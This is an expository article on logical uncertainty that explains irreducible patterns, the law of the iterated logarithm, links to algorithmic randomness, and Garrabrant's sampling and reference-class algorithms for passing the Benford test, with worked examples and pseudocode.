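The factor k(W) allows longer programs a larger deviation because a long program can contain a list of true sentences. For any sequence of truth values, even real coin flips, someone who knew the values could write a program that accepts exactly the first 100 true sentences, so the frequency of truth among the sentences it accepts is 1. For a coin that comes up "true" with probability 0.301, such a list takes just under 3 bits per true sentence, so the program is at least about 290 bits long. With c = 1, the formula allows this program a deviation of about 36 at m = 100, while its actual deviation is 0.699.

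A program that accepts every sentence with even n is short, so its frequency may deviate much less from p. For any particular program, k(W) is constant while √(log log m)/√m shrinks towards zero, so if the program selects infinitely many sentences, its frequency must converge to p.

### The law of the iterated logarithm

The factor √(log log m)/√m determines how quickly the frequency must converge. If a coin comes up "true" with probability 0.301, the share of trues after m flips typically differs from 0.301 by about 0.46/√m, where 0.46 is the square root of 0.301 × 0.699.

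A fixed multiple of 1/√m is too small an allowance, because the inequality has to hold for every m, and in an endless run of flips a real coin exceeds any such multiple infinitely often. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1924, gives the exact size of these recurring deviations. For a coin with probability p, the deviation keeps returning to nearly √(2p(1 − p)) times √(log log m)/√m, and with probability 1 it exceeds any larger multiple of √(log log m)/√m only finitely often. For p = 0.301, √(2p(1 − p)) is 0.65.

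| Flips m | Typical deviation of a 0.301 coin | √(log log m / m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00046 | 0.0016 |

The double logarithm grows very slowly, from 1.5 at a hundred flips to 3.0 at a billion. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this rate because a true random process stays within it with probability 1, and this fails for any formula that shrinks faster as m grows.

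The inequality sets an upper limit on the gap between the frequency and p, but no lower limit. For random digits, *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (2019) gives an expected error of the order of 10,000 in a billion terms. *Leading Digits of Mersenne Numbers* (2017) reports that 301,029,995 of the first billion powers of 2 begin with a 1, while Benford's law predicts 301,029,995.66. Random digits would almost never come so close. The powers of 2 therefore satisfy the inequality easily when W accepts everything, but they fail it for other selection programs.

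### Sequences that fail

The simplest failure is a sequence whose truth values alternate, such as the one where sentence n is "n is even". The share of true sentences among the first m is always within 1/(2m) of ½, so p can only be ½. Let W accept only the sentences with even n. These are all true, so r(m, W) is always 1 and the deviation is always ½.

Suppose this program is 50 bits long and c is 1. The formula allows a deviation of 6.2 at m = 100, 0.75 at m = 10,000 and 0.08 at m = 1,000,000. The allowance falls below ½ at about m = 23,000, and from then on the program violates the inequality. A larger c only delays this, to about m = 300 million for c = 100. The sequence is therefore not an irreducible pattern for any p. But the sentences with even n form a pattern with probability 1, and those with odd n form a pattern with probability 0. A good predictor should give these probabilities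 and not ½.

The sentences "the first digit of 3ᵏ is a 1" fail in the same way, because a short program can compute each first digit and accept only the true sentences. The first digits of 2 to the power n² are harder to distinguish from random digits. Cai and colleagues examined the first billion terms and found that 9.06257% of consecutive pairs both begin with a 1, compared with 9.06191% for independent digits. They proved that in the long run pairs of consecutive first digits behave as if they were independent, while triples do not. The sequence would therefore look random to someone who checked only single digits and pairs. But a program can compute each first digit from n² × log₁₀(2), so this sequence fails too.

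### Real coin flips pass

The definition is meant to describe sequences that look like coin flips, so real coin flips should satisfy it. The 2015 preprint proves that they do. Suppose that for each N in S, we flip a coin that comes up "provable" with probability p and use the result in place of the sentence's actual provability. Then, with probability 1, S is an irreducible pattern with probability p.

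The proof starts with a single selection program W. W takes only question numbers as input, and these carry no information about the coin, so the flips it selects are also independent flips of the same coin. Let Φ be the largest value the deviation ever reaches, in units of √(log log m)/√m. By the law of the iterated logarithm, Φ is finite with probability 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a threshold x that Φ exceeds with probability at most ε.

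The probability drops rapidly for higher thresholds. Suppose the deviation has just passed x. To pass 2x + 1, it must gain another x from later flips, because the flip that took it past x overshot by at most 1. The later flips are independent of the earlier ones, so the probability of this further gain is again at most ε, and the probability of passing 2x + 1 is at most ε². Repeating the argument gives ε⁴ for about 4x, ε⁸ for about 8x, and so on.

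It remains to cover all the programs at once. Sort them by length into groups of 1 bit, 2 to 3 bits, 4 to 7 bits, 8 to 15 bits and so on. The group from 4 to 7 bits has fewer than 2⁸ programs, which is 4⁴. Because of the factor k(W), each of them has an allowance of at least 4 times that of a one-bit program, so it exceeds its allowance with probability at most ε⁴. The probability that any program in the group does so is at most 4⁴ε⁴, or (4ε)⁴. Adding up all the groups gives

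4ε + (4ε)² + (4ε)⁴ + (4ε)⁸ + …

For ε = 0.01, the sum is about 0.042, so the probability that one constant works for all programs and all m is more than 95%. A smaller ε requires a larger constant and brings this probability closer to 1. The probability that some constant works is therefore 1.

In the later forum post *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant was open to other definitions of an irreducible pattern, as long as a random process would almost surely produce such a pattern.

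### Comparison with algorithmic randomness

Mathematicians had tried to define random sequences long before 2015. In their 2019 survey *Algorithmic Randomness*, Rodney Downey and Denis Hirschfeldt trace the effort to Richard von Mises, who proposed in 1919 that the frequency of 1s in a random sequence should be the same in every subsequence that a selection rule picks out. The sequence formed by writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another fails this condition. Zeros and ones are equally frequent in the long run, but a simple rule can pick out an infinite subsequence containing only 1s.

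Von Mises could not allow every possible rule, because for any sequence some rule picks exactly the places that hold a 0. Alonzo Church later suggested allowing only rules that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only rules computed by programs that run within time T(N).

In 1939 Jean Ville found a flaw in von Mises's approach. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) reports his result that, for any countable collection of selection rules, there is a sequence where 1s have frequency ½ in every subsequence the rules select, yet no initial stretch has more 1s than 0s. Nobody would believe such a sequence came from a fair coin. Ville suggested adding the law of the iterated logarithm to the tests. The definition of an irreducible pattern applies half of that law, the upper limit on deviations, to every selection program.

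Irreducible patterns can still be lopsided in the way Ville described. For example, if a coin's probability of "true" on flip n is below ½ by a large enough multiple of √(log log n)/√n, the false results stay ahead of the true ones from some point on, but the flips still form an irreducible pattern with probability ½. The lopsidedness does no harm in the Benford test, because the right probability for sentence n still converges to ½.

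Per Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, replaced the selection rules with all the statistical tests that a program could carry out. Each test has levels, and level n may reject at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all sequences. Downey and Hirschfeldt give the example of a test for sequences with a 0 in every even place. Level 1 rejects the half of all sequences that have a 0 in the first even place, level 2 rejects the quarter that have 0s in the first two even places, and so on. A sequence fails the test if every level rejects it, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. *Statistical Properties of Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2014) includes a proof that every such sequence obeys the law of the iterated logarithm.

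Under this definition, the truth values of the Benford sentences are not random, and neither are those of any irreducible pattern. L eventually settles every sentence in the sequence, so a program can compute all the truth values. One test rejects, at each level n, every sequence that matches the computed values in the first n places. The sequence of truth values therefore fails this test at every level. A definition that counts a computable sequence as random has to limit the running time of the tests.

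Garrabrant and colleagues give this reason in a footnote, saying that algorithmic randomness generally considers all computable tests. They also say that it focuses on the case p = ½. That is a weaker reason for a new definition, because Martin-Löf's own paper covers biased coins, including those whose bias no program can compute, and proves that the frequency converges in any sequence whose successes occur at random places.

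Definitions of randomness with time limits also existed already. Ker-I Ko's *On the notion of infinite pseudorandom sequences* (1986) adapts three approaches to programs that run in polynomial time: Martin-Löf tests, von Mises's selection rules, and the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. Ko proved that the version with selection rules is weaker than the other two. According to *Sub-computable Bounded Pseudo-Randomness*, Wilber called a set of numbers P-random if every set that a polynomial-time program can recognise agrees with it on half of all numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any probability p and far longer time limits. They also specify a rate of convergence, because their learning algorithm has to judge when a deviation is too large to be due to chance.

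They believe that any reasonable definition inspired by algorithmic randomness would imply theirs, but they do not prove it, and the claim depends heavily on which definitions count as reasonable. *Statistical Properties of Martin-Löf Random Sequences* describes sequences that satisfy one definition, weak randomness, but whose frequencies do not converge as the law of large numbers requires.

An irreducible pattern need not look random to someone who knows the truth values. Suppose the sentences come in pairs, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides which sentence is true and which is false. A Martin-Löf test would reject this sequence because independent flips would sometimes make both sentences in a pair true. But a selection program that cannot settle either sentence in time has no way to exploit the rule. If it picks one sentence from a pair, it gets a fair coin flip, and if it picks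 both, exactly one is true. The sequence is therefore an irreducible pattern with probability ½, and a predictor without time to settle the sentences can do no better than assign ½ to each.

Accepting such sequences makes the generalized test harder, because predictors have to get more sequences right. Later authors restated the idea in terms of average-case complexity, and logical induction has its own definition of a pseudorandom sequence.

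### The generalized test and hard-coding

A predictor passes the generalized Benford test if its answers on every irreducible pattern converge to that pattern's probability p. Its running time is the same as in the original test. A single program has to handle all the patterns, and the questions do not indicate which pattern they belong to.

Always answering log₁₀(2) is no longer enough to pass. Repeatedly putting "not not" in front of the provable sentence "2 + 2 = 4" produces an infinite sequence of provable sentences, because two negations cancel. A program can quickly recognise these sentences by removing pairs of negations and checking whether "2 + 2 = 4" remains. Whichever of them a selection program picks, the fraction that are provable is exactly 1, so the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. Starting with "2 + 2 = 5" gives an irreducible pattern with probability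 0. No constant answer can converge to 1 on the first pattern and 0 on the second.

The same argument works for any provable or disprovable sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* notes that the probabilities from the algorithm that Garrabrant presented converge to 1 along the repeated double negations of every provable sentence and to 0 along those of every disprovable one. Any other predictor that passes the generalized test also has this property.

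A programmer can still try to cover the patterns one by one. One rule could remove the double negations, search for a proof or disproof of the remaining sentence within the time limit, and answer 1 or 0 if it finds one. Since the remaining sentence stays the same as the time limit grows, the search eventually succeeds whenever that sentence is provable or disprovable. Another rule could give log₁₀(2) for the Benford sentences. If the towers' leading digits behave as expected, the sentences "3↑ⁿ3 begins with 31" form a pattern with probability log₁₀(32/31), about 0.014, and a formula could cover all sentences of that type.

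But there are always more patterns. Ko proved that a program can compute, in double exponential time, a sequence that looks random to every polynomial-time program. The same idea works for the longer time limits in the Benford test, because a slow enough program can simulate all the faster ones and choose outputs that none of them can predict. The program can also be biased so that 20% of its outputs are 1s, or 73%. The sentences "this program outputs 1 on input n" then form an irreducible pattern with that probability. No finite list of special cases can cover every such program and every bias, so a predictor needs a general method for finding each pattern's frequency, such as counting how many earlier sentences of the same kind turned out to be provable.

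The generalized test therefore answers most of the hard-coding objection. A programmer could still add a special rule for the Benford sentences to a program that already has a general method, and the test would not detect it. But if the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern, the rule is unnecessary, because the general method converges to the same probability without it.

### Sequences outside the test

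Another weakness is that people can make sensible guesses about many sequences that are not irreducible patterns. Suppose sentence n is true with probability 1/log n, the usual guess for whether n is prime. About 7.9% of the first million sentences would be true, but this share tends to zero as the sequence goes on, so p could only be 0. The share shrinks like 1/log m, much more slowly than the allowance of c√(log log m)/√m, so it eventually exceeds the allowance for any c. The sequence as a whole is therefore not an irreducible pattern, and the test does not require a predictor to answer 1/log n or anything close to it.

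A similar problem arises when sentences are partly predictable. Suppose a quick calculation gives a clue about each sentence, and the frequency of true sentences depends on the clue. If there are ten possible clues, the sentences fall into ten patterns, and the test covers each of them. But if the clue can be any number between 0 and 1 and never repeats, the test applies at most to thin subsequences whose clues happen to converge. A forecaster who was well calibrated for every value of the clue would get no credit for the other sentences.

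The generalized test, like the original, requires nothing at any finite stage. Irreducible patterns also make early answers harder, because c can be as large as necessary, so a pattern can begin with a long misleading stretch. For example, suppose the first million sentences are all true and each later one is decided by a coin flip that gives "true" with probability 0.301. The deviation at m = 1,000,000 is then 0.699, and increasing c by about 430 is enough to allow for it. After those million sentences, a predictor that uses the frequency so far would give about 1 for the next sentence, when the right answer is 0.301.

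### The Benford sentences themselves

Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues assume it, and their proof that the algorithm passes the original Benford test depends on this assumption.

A proof would also show that no program running within T(N) could pick out infinitely many true Benford sentences without also picking false ones. That would be a lower limit on the time a specific calculation takes, and mathematicians have few methods for proving such limits.

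Known results on similar sequences are much weaker than this. Cai and colleagues proved that for almost every number θ greater than 1, the first digits of the sequence 2 to the power θⁿ behave like independent digits over any number of consecutive terms. But they also proved that this is false for θ = 2, which gives the sequence of repeated squares.

According to *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025), it is an open question whether every string of base-3 digits occurs with the expected frequency in log₃(2). A proof that it does would establish the frequencies of strings but not what fast programs can predict.

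The two known first digits cannot test the assumption either, because the inequality in the definition starts at m = 3.

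## Sampling programs that have been right so far

One way to build a general predictor is to try out many programs and rely on those whose past answers were correct. Garrabrant published an algorithm of this kind on 22 June 2015, in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It fails the Benford test. He already had a different algorithm that passes, and he described this one only because he found its failure "surprising and insightful".

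### Solomonoff induction

The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting the next bit of any sequence. It averages the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs larger starting weights. After each bit, the method multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to the bit that appeared. The weight of a program that gave it 0.9 therefore grows ninefold relative to the weight of one that gave it 0.1.

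Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the predictions converge to the right probabilities, with probability 1, whenever some program generates the sequence, even if that program tosses coins. If a prediction that gave probability q to the actual bit receives a penalty of −log₂ q, then on any sequence the mixture's total penalty never exceeds that of a program with starting weight 1/1,000 by more than about 10. But no computer can carry out the method exactly. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can always output the bit to which the predictor gives at most ½, so the predictor never learns that sequence.

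Running time is a more direct obstacle here. The sequence to predict is the list of L's answers, so L is a short program that gets every term right. Solomonoff induction would soon put most of its weight on L, which takes far too long to run on hard questions. The forum post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) proposed using the method without a time limit and updating it on each sentence that a proof search settled. Wei Dai replied that a short program could search all proofs up to length 10¹⁰⁰ and toss a coin for every sentence still open. That program would fit all the evidence and give probability ½ to every hard sentence.

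One alternative is a speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) proves that one such predictor does nearly as well as Solomonoff's on data from fast random processes. But computing its predictions takes doubly exponential time. Garrabrant instead gave every program a time limit and replaced the weighted average with random sampling.

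### The algorithm of June 2015

Garrabrant called the algorithm SIA, for "Solomonoff Induction Inspired Approach". Its input is a program E that prints an endless sequence of bits, and its task is to guess bit N quickly. For the Benford test, E is a version of L that gives up on a sentence after a certain length of proof, so it always reaches the next one. There are two time limits, R(N) for the programs that the algorithm samples and a larger one, T(N), for the algorithm as a whole. To answer question N, it does the following:

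1. Run E for as long as the time limit allows. This gives the first n answers exactly, where n is much smaller than N.
2. Draw a random program, which may itself toss coins. Each extra bit of length makes a program eight times less likely to be drawn.
3. Run the program and compare its first n answers with E's. If any answer is wrong or late, discard the program and draw again.
4. When a program gets all n right, let it run on, and use its answer to question N as the guess.

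The time limit in step 3 is g·R(i) for answer i, where g is a random whole number that is rarely large. A program can therefore exceed R by any constant factor, but the larger the factor, the less likely the program is to finish in time. The algorithm always guesses 0 or 1, and the probability it assigns to a sentence is its chance of printing 1.

Suppose the first ten answers are known. A program that tosses a fair coin for each gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts, while a program with a correct rule always does. If the rule makes the program three bits longer, the program is 512 times less likely to be drawn, but it is still chosen twice as often as the coin-tosser. If the rule adds four bits, the coin-tosser is chosen four times as often. Every three further known answers make up for one more bit of rule.

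The coin-tosser also guarantees that the search ends. It reproduces any n answers with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the average number of draws is at most a constant times 2ⁿ. To stay within T(N), the algorithm keeps running E only while 4ⁿ·R(N)·log R(N)·N is less than T(N). With R(N) = N² and T(N) = N⁴, the algorithm has checked at most eight answers by question one million.

### The weak test and the full test

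Garrabrant wrote that SIA passes the weak Benford test, in which the predictor knows that only the Benford sentences count, and that it "probably fails" the full test. He had not written up the complete proof for the weak test.

The argument for the weak test starts from a program that answers "true" with probability 0.301 on the Benford sentences. The sentences were still about n↑ⁿn, which begins with 1 whenever n is a power of 10, so the program always answers "true" in those cases. The test assumes that no program can do better by more than a constant factor. Any particular program that keeps giving other probabilities eventually falls behind, but a commenter worried that a different wrong program might be ahead at every stage.

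Garrabrant replied by considering a program that picks another program at random, choosing each program of length ℓ with probability about 2^−ℓ, and runs it. This combined program does at least 2^−ℓ times as well as any program of length ℓ. It cannot beat the 0.301 program by more than a constant factor c, so no program of length ℓ can beat the 0.301 program by more than a factor of c·2^ℓ. SIA draws each program of length ℓ with probability proportional to 2^−3ℓ, so even a program with the largest possible lead has a share of at most about c·2^−2ℓ, and the combined share of all the long programs is negligible. If SIA drew programs in proportion to 2^−ℓ, the two factors would cancel and the argument would fail.

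For a while the same reasoning seemed to work for the full test. If a program does well on all sentences but gives ½ on the Benford sentences, it can be modified with a rule that answers "true" with probability 0.301 on those sentences only. Each Benford sentence then raises the modified program's chance of having been right so far, relative to the original's, by a factor of about 1.085. If the rule takes 50 bits, the modified program is 2¹⁵⁰ times less likely to be drawn, but its higher chance of being right outweighs this after about 1,280 Benford sentences.

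This leaves out any link between a program's answers. A program prints all its answers in a single run, so it can store its earlier guesses and use them later. If its answers to other questions depend on its guesses about the Benford sentences, a rule that replaces those guesses can make the other answers worse.

### The exclusive-or sequence

Garrabrant posted an example of this failure with exact numbers on 22 July 2015, again in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It uses a function f with values 0 or 1. Computing f(n) takes 2ⁿ steps, and for large n no faster program can predict f(n) better than a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3.

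At even places 2k, the sequence E has the bit f(2k). At odd places 2k + 1, it has f(2k + 1) XOR f(10ᵏ). XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. For example, place 21 combines f(21) with f(10,000,000,000), and place 10,000,000,000, which is even, has f(10,000,000,000) alone.

The sampled programs get about N² steps on question N. That is too few to compute f(N), so the right probability at even places is 1/3. At place 21 a program has 441 steps, while f(21) takes about two million, and f(10,000,000,000) is far out of reach. The right probability there follows from the four possible cases:

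| f(2k + 1) | f(10ᵏ) | Bit at place 2k + 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

The bit is 1 in the two middle rows, so the right answer at odd places is 4/9.

When a program reaches place 10,000,000,000, it has 10²⁰ steps, enough to compute f(21) easily, and it has stored its guess for place 21. If f(21) is 0, the two places have the same bit, and if f(21) is 1, they have opposite bits. A program that copies its earlier guess when f(21) is 0 and reverses it when f(21) is 1 is right at place 10,000,000,000 exactly when it was right at place 21. If it was wrong at place 21, the sampler will eventually discard it anyway, so a second wrong guess does it no further harm.

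A program that answers 1 with probability 1/3 at each power of 10 is right with probability 1/3 if the bit is 1 and 2/3 if it is 0. The copying program is always right, so at each power of 10 it is 3 or 1.5 times as likely to be right, with a geometric mean of about 1.89. After ten powers of 10, it is about 580 times as likely to have been right every time. If copying takes 100 extra bits of program, the copying program makes up for its length after about 327 powers of 10. From then on, most of the surviving programs are copying programs.

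A copier's guess at place 2k + 1 is 1 with probability 4/9. At place 10ᵏ, SIA's probability is therefore 4/9 when f(2k + 1) is 0 and 5/9 when it is 1. The probability keeps switching between these values, so it never converges to 1/3. Since f(2k + 1) is 0 two thirds of the time, the probability's long-run average is 13/27, about 0.48.

The post sets T(k) = k³, which is slightly too short for SIA as printed in June, because the running-time check would keep E from ever running past the start. A longer limit such as k⁴ fixes this without changing the argument.

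### Scoring all the answers together

A copying program has no evidence for changing its answer at place 10ᵏ. Computing f(2k + 1) gives no information about f(10ᵏ), and neither does the stored guess for place 2k + 1, which was made without that calculation. The calculation should change the guess for place 2k + 1. If f(2k + 1) is 0, the right probability for that place is 1/3, not 4/9. But the program has already printed that guess, so the two answers can agree only if the program changes the one at place 10ᵏ.

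SIA favors this because it keeps a program only if all its checked answers are right. A program's score is therefore the probability that they are all right, and links between answers can raise that probability even when they make the answers to one kind of question worse. Copying would do worse if the sampler judged programs only on the powers of 10, where the expected squared error is 0.222 for a program that answers 1/3 and 0.247 for the programs that copy.

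The delay before an answer can be checked makes this worse. Checking the guess at place 2k + 1 requires f(10ᵏ), which takes 2 to the power 10ᵏ steps to compute, so the program always answers question 10ᵏ before the guess can be checked. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, which opened Garrabrant's next series of posts, treats such delays as a main source of difficulty. The problem is almost completely solved when a predictor can compute every earlier answer before the next question, but one of the most valuable properties is provably impossible when answers can arrive much later.

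Mixtures of predictors can fail on one kind of question even without time limits. In the 2018 discussion, cousin_it gave an example with only two hypotheses of equal weight. Under the first, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the others are random. Under the second, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the others are random. If the actual sequence is all 0s, each odd bit doubles the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first, and each even bit reverses this. The mixture therefore gives 0 a probability of 2/3 at every even place forever, although the first hypothesis has predicted every even bit correctly.

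Garrabrant described a more damaging case in the same discussion. Suppose all even bits are 1, the odd bits follow no computable rule, and the mixture includes a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. This hypothesis gains weight on the odd bits and can then give a 90% chance that the next even bit is 0. It loses weight when that bit turns out to be 1, but regains it on later odd bits and can repeat the mistake. When cousin_it asked whether this was an objection to Bayesian reasoning in general, Garrabrant replied that it applies only when the prior gives the real world probability 0. This is normal in logical uncertainty, where no program fast enough to be in the mixture can reproduce all of L's answers.

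It is still not fully known how ordinary Solomonoff induction behaves on part of a sequence. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who persuaded cousin_it to retract the proposal, cited a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. They proved that one version learns any computable rule that fixes certain bits exactly, but left open whether this extends to rules that give only a probability for those bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that it does for a variant of the method and leaves the question open for the original. In that variant, programs can consult the mixture's own predictions. As Garrabrant noted in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, such a program can repeat the mixture's prediction wherever it has none of its own, so those predictions can't count against it.

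### The biconditional example

Garrabrant's June post had used a different example, built from the Benford sentences. Let A(n) be n↑ⁿn, ignoring the rare cases where it is a power of 10. The example starts with an early Benford sentence, "the first digit of A(n) is a 1", and a much later one, "the first digit of A(A(n)) is a 1". A third sentence, a biconditional, says that the early sentence is true if and only if the late one is.

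A predictor that can compute neither digit should give the biconditional the probability that both sentences are true or both are false, which is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.579. By the time the late sentence comes up, a program can compute the first digit of A(n). If that digit is 1, the program must give the late sentence the same answer it gave the biconditional to keep its answers consistent. Garrabrant concluded that the late sentence would get the wrong probability.

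Demski agreed that SIA was doing something wrong but doubted this example. When a program answers the biconditional, it has already guessed the early sentence and can look that guess up. It can then answer "true" with probability 0.301 if the guess was "true" and 0.699 if it was "false". The sampler later removes the programs whose early guess was wrong. The remaining programs work out the answer to the late sentence from their other two answers, and in both cases it is "true" with probability 0.301, as it should be.

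Programs that link their guesses in this way give all three sentences the right probability. In one reply, Garrabrant objected that the biconditionals also form a pattern, with probability 0.579, and would now get the wrong answers. But the early guess is "true" with probability 0.301, so the overall chance of answering "true" to the biconditional is 0.301 × 0.301 + 0.699 × 0.699, which is 0.579.

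In another reply he accepted Demski's point and changed the example so that E would accept only the late sentences and the biconditionals. A program can still guess whether the early sentence is true, but the sampler never checks the guess, so it doesn't remove programs that guess wrong. The surviving programs answer "true" to the late sentence with probability 0.579 if the early sentence is true and 0.421 if it is false. Demski agreed that this version worked. He wrote that the answers would still average 0.301, but weighting the two probabilities by how often each case occurs gives about 0.47.

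The exclusive-or sequence has the same structure. The bit f(2k + 1) never appears in it on its own, so no program has to predict that bit.

### What remains unproved

Demski wrote that his walk-through was "still not a proof", though he thought it could become one. Garrabrant also acknowledged that he had no proof that SIA fails the full test. He argued that the algorithm's code does not depend on E, so there is no reason to expect it to work on L when it fails on a restricted version of L. But unlike the restricted version, L includes the early Benford sentences in its list of questions, and Demski's analysis shows that the method can avoid the error when it has to answer them. The examples show that SIA fails on simple sequences, so it cannot be trusted as a general predictor, but its failure on L itself is likely but unproven.

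In the June post, Garrabrant also made the much broader conjecture that any method fails the Benford test if it scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them according to score and complexity. Nobody in the discussion offered a proof.

The conjecture can hold only if it is limited to methods that score programs on every question. *The Bayes Score Meliorizer*, a later forum post, describes a method that also samples programs and scores their answers, but lets each program answer only some questions. A new program replaces the current one if it does much better on the questions that both answer. A program that answers only the Benford sentences is therefore compared with its rivals on those sentences alone, and their better answers to other questions don't count. The post sketches a proof that this method passes the generalized Benford test for patterns whose probability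 is a rational number.

Garrabrant also proposed a repair that keeps the scoring but discards the stored guesses. He described it in a post written after conversations with Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, and it also appears in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. To answer question n, the algorithm guesses the whole sequence again. For each place from 1 to n, it draws a new program, tests it on the known answers, and gives it 2ⁿ steps to guess the next bit from the guesses so far. All the guesses therefore come from programs with the same amount of time, and they don't have to match those of what Garrabrant called the algorithm's "past dumber self".

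In an example like the exclusive-or sequence, with f slow enough for these longer limits, the new guess for place 2k + 1 can use f(2k + 1). If f(2k + 1) is 0, that guess is 1 with probability 1/3, and copying it gives 1/3 at place 10ᵏ. If f(2k + 1) is 1, the guess is 1 with probability 2/3, and reversing it also gives 1/3. Garrabrant suspected that the algorithm gets simple cases like this right, but he had no positive results about it. The algorithm he proved to pass the test does not sample programs.

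## The reference-class algorithm

Garrabrant proved that an algorithm called the Benford learner passes the generalized Benford test. To guess the probability of sentence N, it looks for a simple class of sentences that includes N and calculates what fraction of the members L has settled so far were provable. It also checks whether any simple subclass that includes N has a clearly different fraction. If none does, it uses the fraction for the whole class as its answer.

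Philosophers call such a group a reference class. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes Hans Reichenbach, who advised using the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled". A doctor following this rule would estimate the probability that a patient has hepatitis from the share of similar patients who have it.

A mathematical sentence also belongs to many classes. "The first digit of 3↑⁵⁰3 is a 1" is a sentence about a power of 3, a Benford sentence, and a Benford sentence with an even n. Narrowing the class far enough leaves hardly any settled members, so Reichenbach's rule depends heavily on what "suitable" means. The Benford learner starts with a class that has a short description and moves to one with a longer description only when the settled sentences show a difference in frequency. In the conference paper, Garrabrant and colleagues argue that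 if a simple class passes tests for pseudorandomness, a different class is unlikely to give better predictions.

The learner's programs only sort sentences into classes, whereas SIA's programs make guesses. All the learner's truth values come from L, so it has no stored guesses to copy. Copying stored guesses caused SIA's error on the exclusive-or sequence. At place 10ᵏ of that sequence, the learner could use the class of all powers of 10, where a third of the bits are 1s. The subclass of places where f(2k + 1) is 0 has the same frequency, so the calculation that caused SIA's error makes no difference.

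### The parts of the score

The learner works with pairs of programs, a reference-class program X that picks out a class and a checking program Y that picks out a subclass of it. Both must accept N within T(N) steps, because a class that leaves out sentence N gives no evidence about it. Any program can be used as X or Y.

For each pair, the learner takes the sentences that both programs accept, in order of their question numbers. It runs L on each for T(N) steps and stops at the first one that L cannot settle. The sentences before that one form the sample. Q is its size, and F is the fraction that L found provable. As N grows, L gets more time for the early sentences, so the samples get longer. X and Y get T(i) steps on question i regardless of N, so the classes never change.

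Let K(X) and K(Y) be the lengths of the two programs in bits, and let P be a probability that the learner is considering as its answer. Garrabrant and colleagues give the combination of P, X and Y the score

max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

Lower scores are better. The second part, which we call the evidence term, measures how badly P fits the sample. It comes from the inequality that defines an irreducible pattern, |r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m. We replace r with F, W with Y, m with Q and p with P, then solve for c. The result is the smallest constant that would allow the deviation in this sample.

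If X recognises an irreducible pattern with probability P, the evidence term never exceeds a single constant, whatever Y and the sample size are. If P is wrong, the term grows roughly in proportion to √Q. Dividing by K(Y) allows larger deviations for longer checking programs, just as the definition of an irreducible pattern does for longer selection programs.

A class X never scores below K(X), however well P fits it, so a 20-bit class scores at least 20. The score thus compares a program's length with a statistical deviation, although there is no principled reason to equate one bit with one unit of c. Garrabrant's proof works because both quantities stay bounded when P is right.

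Garrabrant and colleagues set log q to 1 whenever q is less than 2, which keeps the double logarithm positive. They also require a prefix-free code, in which no program's code is the beginning of another's. This rules out a program of zero bits, so K(Y) is never zero.

### The search

The learner tries N + 1 possible answers, 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each P, it goes through the checking programs, finds the X with the lowest score for each Y, and records the worst of these lowest scores. The P with the smallest recorded value is the answer. In symbols, the learner minimises over P the maximum over Y of the minimum over X of the score. Written out as pseudocode, with logarithms to base 2 for program lengths, the search is:

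```
best = N, answer = 0
for P = 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1:
    worst = 0
    for each Y under log N bits that accepts N in T(N) steps:
        lowest = N
        for each X under log N bits that accepts N in T(N) steps:
            A = 0, R = 0
            for i = 1, 2, ..., N:
                if X and Y both accept i in T(i) steps:
                    run L on i for T(N) steps
                    if L accepts i, add 1 to A
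                    if L rejects i, add 1 to R
                    if L does neither, leave this loop
            Q = A + R, F = A / Q
            lowest = smaller of lowest and score(X, Y, P)
        worst = larger of worst and lowest
    if worst < best: best = worst, answer = P
return answer
```

The version above considers only checking programs Y that accept N, as does the lemma that describes the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues' published pseudocode instead checks whether Y accepts N only inside the loop over X. If Y rejects N, the lowest score for that Y therefore stays at its starting value of N, and so does the worst score for every P. No P then improves on the starting value of "best", so the program always returns 0. When a sample is empty, F is 0 divided by 0, and the sensible reading is that the evidence term is 0.

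The alternating sequence from the discussion of irreducible patterns, in which every second sentence is true, shows how the search works. Suppose that program A accepts the whole sequence and is 20 bits long, and program B accepts only the sentences with even n, all of them true, and is 30 bits long. Sentence N is one with an even n. If A and B are the only programs and the samples are large, the lowest scores are:

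| | Y = A | Y = B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = ½ | 20, with X = A | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| P = 1 | 30, with X = B | 20, with X = A | 30 |

At P = ½, class A fits perfectly as long as Y is A. When Y is B, the sample contains only even cases whichever X the learner tries, so F is 1 and the evidence term keeps growing. At P = 1, class B fits for both checking programs, and the score never exceeds 30. The score at P = ½ rises above the score at P = 1 when its evidence term passes 30, which takes about 9 million settled sentences with even n. The same eventually happens at every other P below 1.

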